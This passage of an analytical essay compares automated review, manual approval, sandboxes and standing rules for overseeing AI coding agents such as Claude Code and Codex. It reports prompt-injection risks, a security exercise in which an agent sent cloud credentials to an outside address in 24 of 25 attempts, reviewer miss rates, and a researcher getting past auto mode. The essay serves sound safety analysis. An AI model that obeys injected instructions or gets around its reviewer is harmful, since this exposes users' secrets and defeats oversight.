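OpenAI reports that Codex sessions inside the company stop for human approval about 200 times less often with automated review than with manual approval. Anthropic reports a much smaller reduction, 84%, for its sandbox, although the companies measured different products and work. It is harder to establish how much harm automated review prevents.

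### Serious harm in real sessions

The main evidence from everyday use is the comparison of flagged Claude Code sessions mentioned earlier. Serious unintended harm occurred in 2.4% of the flagged sessions with automated review and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Anthropic rated harm from 0 to 10 and counted it as serious from 7, the level for damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Automated review also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

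The sessions came only from users who had agreed to share their data, and Anthropic doesn't say what fraction of sessions its safety systems flagged in each mode. The table uses invented rates, per 10,000 sessions, to show why the missing rates matter.

| | Sessions flagged | Serious harm among them | Sessions with serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 100 | 6.3% | 6.3 |
| Automated review, flagged equally often | 100 | 2.4% | 2.4 |
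| Automated review, flagged three times as often | 300 | 2.4% | 7.2 |

If the systems flagged sessions with automated review more than about 2.6 times as often, those sessions would have the higher overall rate of detected harm. This could happen if people give agents longer tasks when they don't have to approve each step, since longer sessions contain more actions that might trigger a flag. If the systems flagged sessions with automated review less often, automated review would be even safer than it appears from the published figures.

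Users also chose their own mode. Someone working on a live database might prefer manual approval because the agent can do more serious damage there. Automated review would then look safer partly because people used it for safer work. It could instead look less safe than it is if careless users were quicker to give up manual approval. Anthropic could have avoided this problem by first giving the new default to a random half of its users.

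Anthropic's figures on whether the work users want still gets done have the same weakness. Business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, but the most productive developers may have adopted it first. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, but the company kept auto mode as its default, which suggests developers found the blocks tolerable.

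### A check that sometimes misses

In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) objected to relying on an AI model for protection against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. He called such protections "non-deterministic by nature", meaning that the model might block an attack once and allow it another time. He wanted agents to run by default in a sandbox that predictably limits their access to files and the network.

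Occasional misses also add up. If a reviewer misses 17% of overreaching actions and each miss is independent, an agent that attempts four of them has a 53% chance of getting at least one through, and an agent that attempts ten has an 84% chance. A working sandbox that forbids writing outside the project blocks the tenth such attempt as reliably as the first.

Anthropic accepts that any probabilistic defence will sometimes fail, and one of its own security exercises showed why a firm boundary is useful. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending cloud credentials to an outside address, and the agent sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. A reviewer that looks for actions the user didn't request is unlikely to flag this, because the user supplied the instructions. A sandbox that blocks the outside address would still stop the credentials from leaving.

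The reply to Willison is that a reviewer should be compared with what people would otherwise do. Anthropic's engineers called 17% a substantial improvement on bypass mode but arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. Few people review that carefully all day. In August, Willison agreed that auto mode was better than constant approval, but pointed out that it had missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's tester experiment. He wanted more independent evidence on prompt injection.

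Anthropic had hired an outside company to test this, and none of the 720 attempted attacks succeeded against its models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models in bypass mode, so the test is better evidence of the models' own resistance than of the reviewer's effectiveness. Later that month, an outside researcher reported getting past auto mode, and Willison concluded in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) that agents at risk of attack need a sandbox.

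A sandbox can't distinguish wanted from unwanted actions inside its boundary, so if it lets an agent edit the project, it usually also lets the agent ruin it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a combination of the two methods, in which Codex's sandbox keeps the same limits and the model reviews only requests to cross them. The model's mistakes can let particular actions through, but the boundary still applies to everything else. This seems the best answer to Willison's objection, although the reviewer still doesn't protect against a destructive edit inside the project.

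### Rules written in advance

Rules written in advance should save effort, because one decision can replace many later ones. Yan's August 2026 experiment with 113 people tested this. It compared those who set four standing rules for their imaginary assistant with the two groups described earlier, one that approved every action and one that had help from a model.

| | Approved every action | Had help from a model | Wrote their own rules |
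|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules reduced prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the people who wrote them blocked less overreach than either of the other groups. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the group that had a model's help, but this gap was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. In all three groups, the assistant completed nearly all the necessary actions.

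Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask" rules, which sent 199 of the 245 overreaching actions to the participants for approval. Participants approved 133 of them. "Allow" rules let another 15 run, and "never" rules stopped the other 31. Participants had therefore approved, when asked, 90% of the overreaching actions that ran.

It is less clear why the rule writers approved two-thirds of these prompts, compared with 40% among people who had to approve everything. Part of the gap may exist because people who objected to a whole category could choose "never" and so not see those prompts. But even counting actions that rules settled automatically, 60% of overreach went through in this group. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan's data can't confirm this, and all three groups reported feeling in control.

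The rules also saved less effort than the fall in prompts suggests. Five of the 18 actions didn't fit any of the four categories, so they ran automatically whatever the participants chose. Someone who chose "ask" for everything would have received 13 prompts, so the participants' decisions saved only about two prompts per participant. At roughly nine seconds per prompt, that saved 19 seconds, while writing the rules took about 31. If the next day had been similar, the total time saved over the two days would have exceeded the time spent writing the rules.

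Deciding early therefore saves effort only if people commit to an answer, and participants had good reasons not to. All the requests to read private information turned out to be overreach, so "never" would have been the best rule for that category. Participants couldn't have known this when they wrote their rules, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask". "Never" rules also blocked wanted work. Across all four categories, they stopped 11 necessary actions as well as the 31 overreaching ones.

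In Yan's experiment, the assistant was imaginary, nobody's money was at risk, and the four broad categories gave people little room to write precise rules. Late in the study, Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group only, though the result was similar without them. The experiment shows that people may use standing rules to postpone decisions, but it doesn't show that such rules always fail.

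Yan suggests letting people build narrower rules from decisions they have already made. For instance, after a user has approved several messages to the same recipient, the assistant could offer to stop asking about messages to that recipient. Users also need to be able to correct their rules. Only six of the 21 systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly let users change or withdraw permission later.

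### Reversible actions, exceptions and rare prompts

When a mistake can be undone, users can limit the harm even if they didn't spot it beforehand. Claude Code's auto mode doesn't review most edits to project files, partly because developers can check them afterwards and restore an earlier version. Before running a command that might discard unsaved changes, Claude Code checks whether there are any and passes the result to the reviewing model. Cowork can give an agent permission to read and change files in a folder but not delete them.

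Yan proposes that before a reversible action, the assistant show a short countdown and then go ahead unless the user stops it. This would suit people who already prefer watching an agent to approving each step. The countdown takes no effort from users who want the action, but it protects only those who are watching or can undo the action later. Neither watching nor undoing helps once a stranger has read a private message or copied a password, so actions that could expose these need a check beforehand.

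A person who needs an exception should also be able to get it quickly, unlike the energy company's employees, who waited about a week for access to files. Claude Code lists recently blocked actions so the user can approve one and have the agent retry it. The user can also approve an action in the chat, but has to be specific. To let the agent overwrite shared code, for example, the user has to name the branch rather than just say "you can force-push." The approval normally covers only one action, so the user can finish the task without loosening other restrictions.

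Hard denies, such as the one on sending secrets to an outside destination, have no such exception. A developer who leaves auto mode to get past one also restores his old broad allow rules, so switching modes for a single upload may let the agent run any Python script without review. A temporary exception for that upload would expose him to less risk.

Prompts can still be worthwhile for rare, serious actions. Suppose a prompt appears once a month, takes ten seconds to read, and concerns a dangerous command 1% of the time. Even if the user caught only 13.6% of those commands, the prompt would be worth reading if an accident wasted more than about two hours. Users would also be less likely to become habituated to it, especially if it looked different from routine messages.

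Claude Code's allow rules can't pre-approve commands that would delete the user's home folder, the working folder or important system folders. In auto mode and bypass mode, Claude Code refuses such a command if the user doesn't answer the terminal prompt within two minutes, so an absent user doesn't hold up the agent indefinitely.

Such a prompt is hard to keep rare because Claude Code can't always determine what a complicated command will delete, so it also prompts about some commands that may be harmless. Anthropic provides separate ways to turn off the check for several kinds of command. For isolated machines, it also provides a way to turn off the prompt entirely in bypass mode. These options suggest that some people kept seeing the prompt during legitimate work. The check can also miss dangerous deletions, so Anthropic advises against using it in place of a sandbox.

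### Restrictions users cannot remove

When a user removes a restriction, other people, like the colleagues who bore most of the loss in the earlier calculation, may suffer the consequences. A company can prevent this by making some restrictions compulsory. Claude Code lets administrators disable bypass mode, require the sandbox and forbid the agent from retrying commands outside it. OpenAI requires its own employees' Codex agents to stay in a sandbox.

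A fixed restriction can also take less effort than an optional one, since users don't have to keep deciding whether to enforce it. This matters most when they lack the knowledge to decide well. Anthropic argues that office workers shouldn't have to judge Cowork's shell commands, and that administrators should give them a boundary that is "absolute and always-on".

That boundary made Cowork less reliable and harder to monitor. The first version ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that could access only the user's chosen folder and Cowork's settings. When the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork couldn't work, so Anthropic moved the main agent program out of it and left inside only the code that the agent runs. Customers' security software also couldn't monitor what happened inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs later, but Anthropic admits that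 this isn't the same as monitoring the agent while it works.

A single fixed rule may also suit some people badly. Michael and Roesner give the example of an agent that can send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule would stop someone from using a specialist travel agency, and it would still give the agent too much freedom for someone who never wanted it to share those details.

Users who can't remove a restriction may stop using the agent that has it. A developer who needs a blocked website could copy the project to his own laptop and run another agent there, much as an employee in Kirlappos's research might use a personal machine to get around a company web filter. The developer's company would then have less control than if it had allowed the website. None of the studies of AI agents measured how often this happens.

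Fixed restrictions are easiest to justify when almost no legitimate task needs the forbidden action. Few developers need an agent to erase their home folder or publish the company's passwords, so blocking these actions rarely gets in their way. Fixed restrictions on websites and shared files are harder to justify, because one project may need access that would be dangerous in another. Developers have much less reason to work around the restriction if an administrator can open one site for one project within a few minutes.
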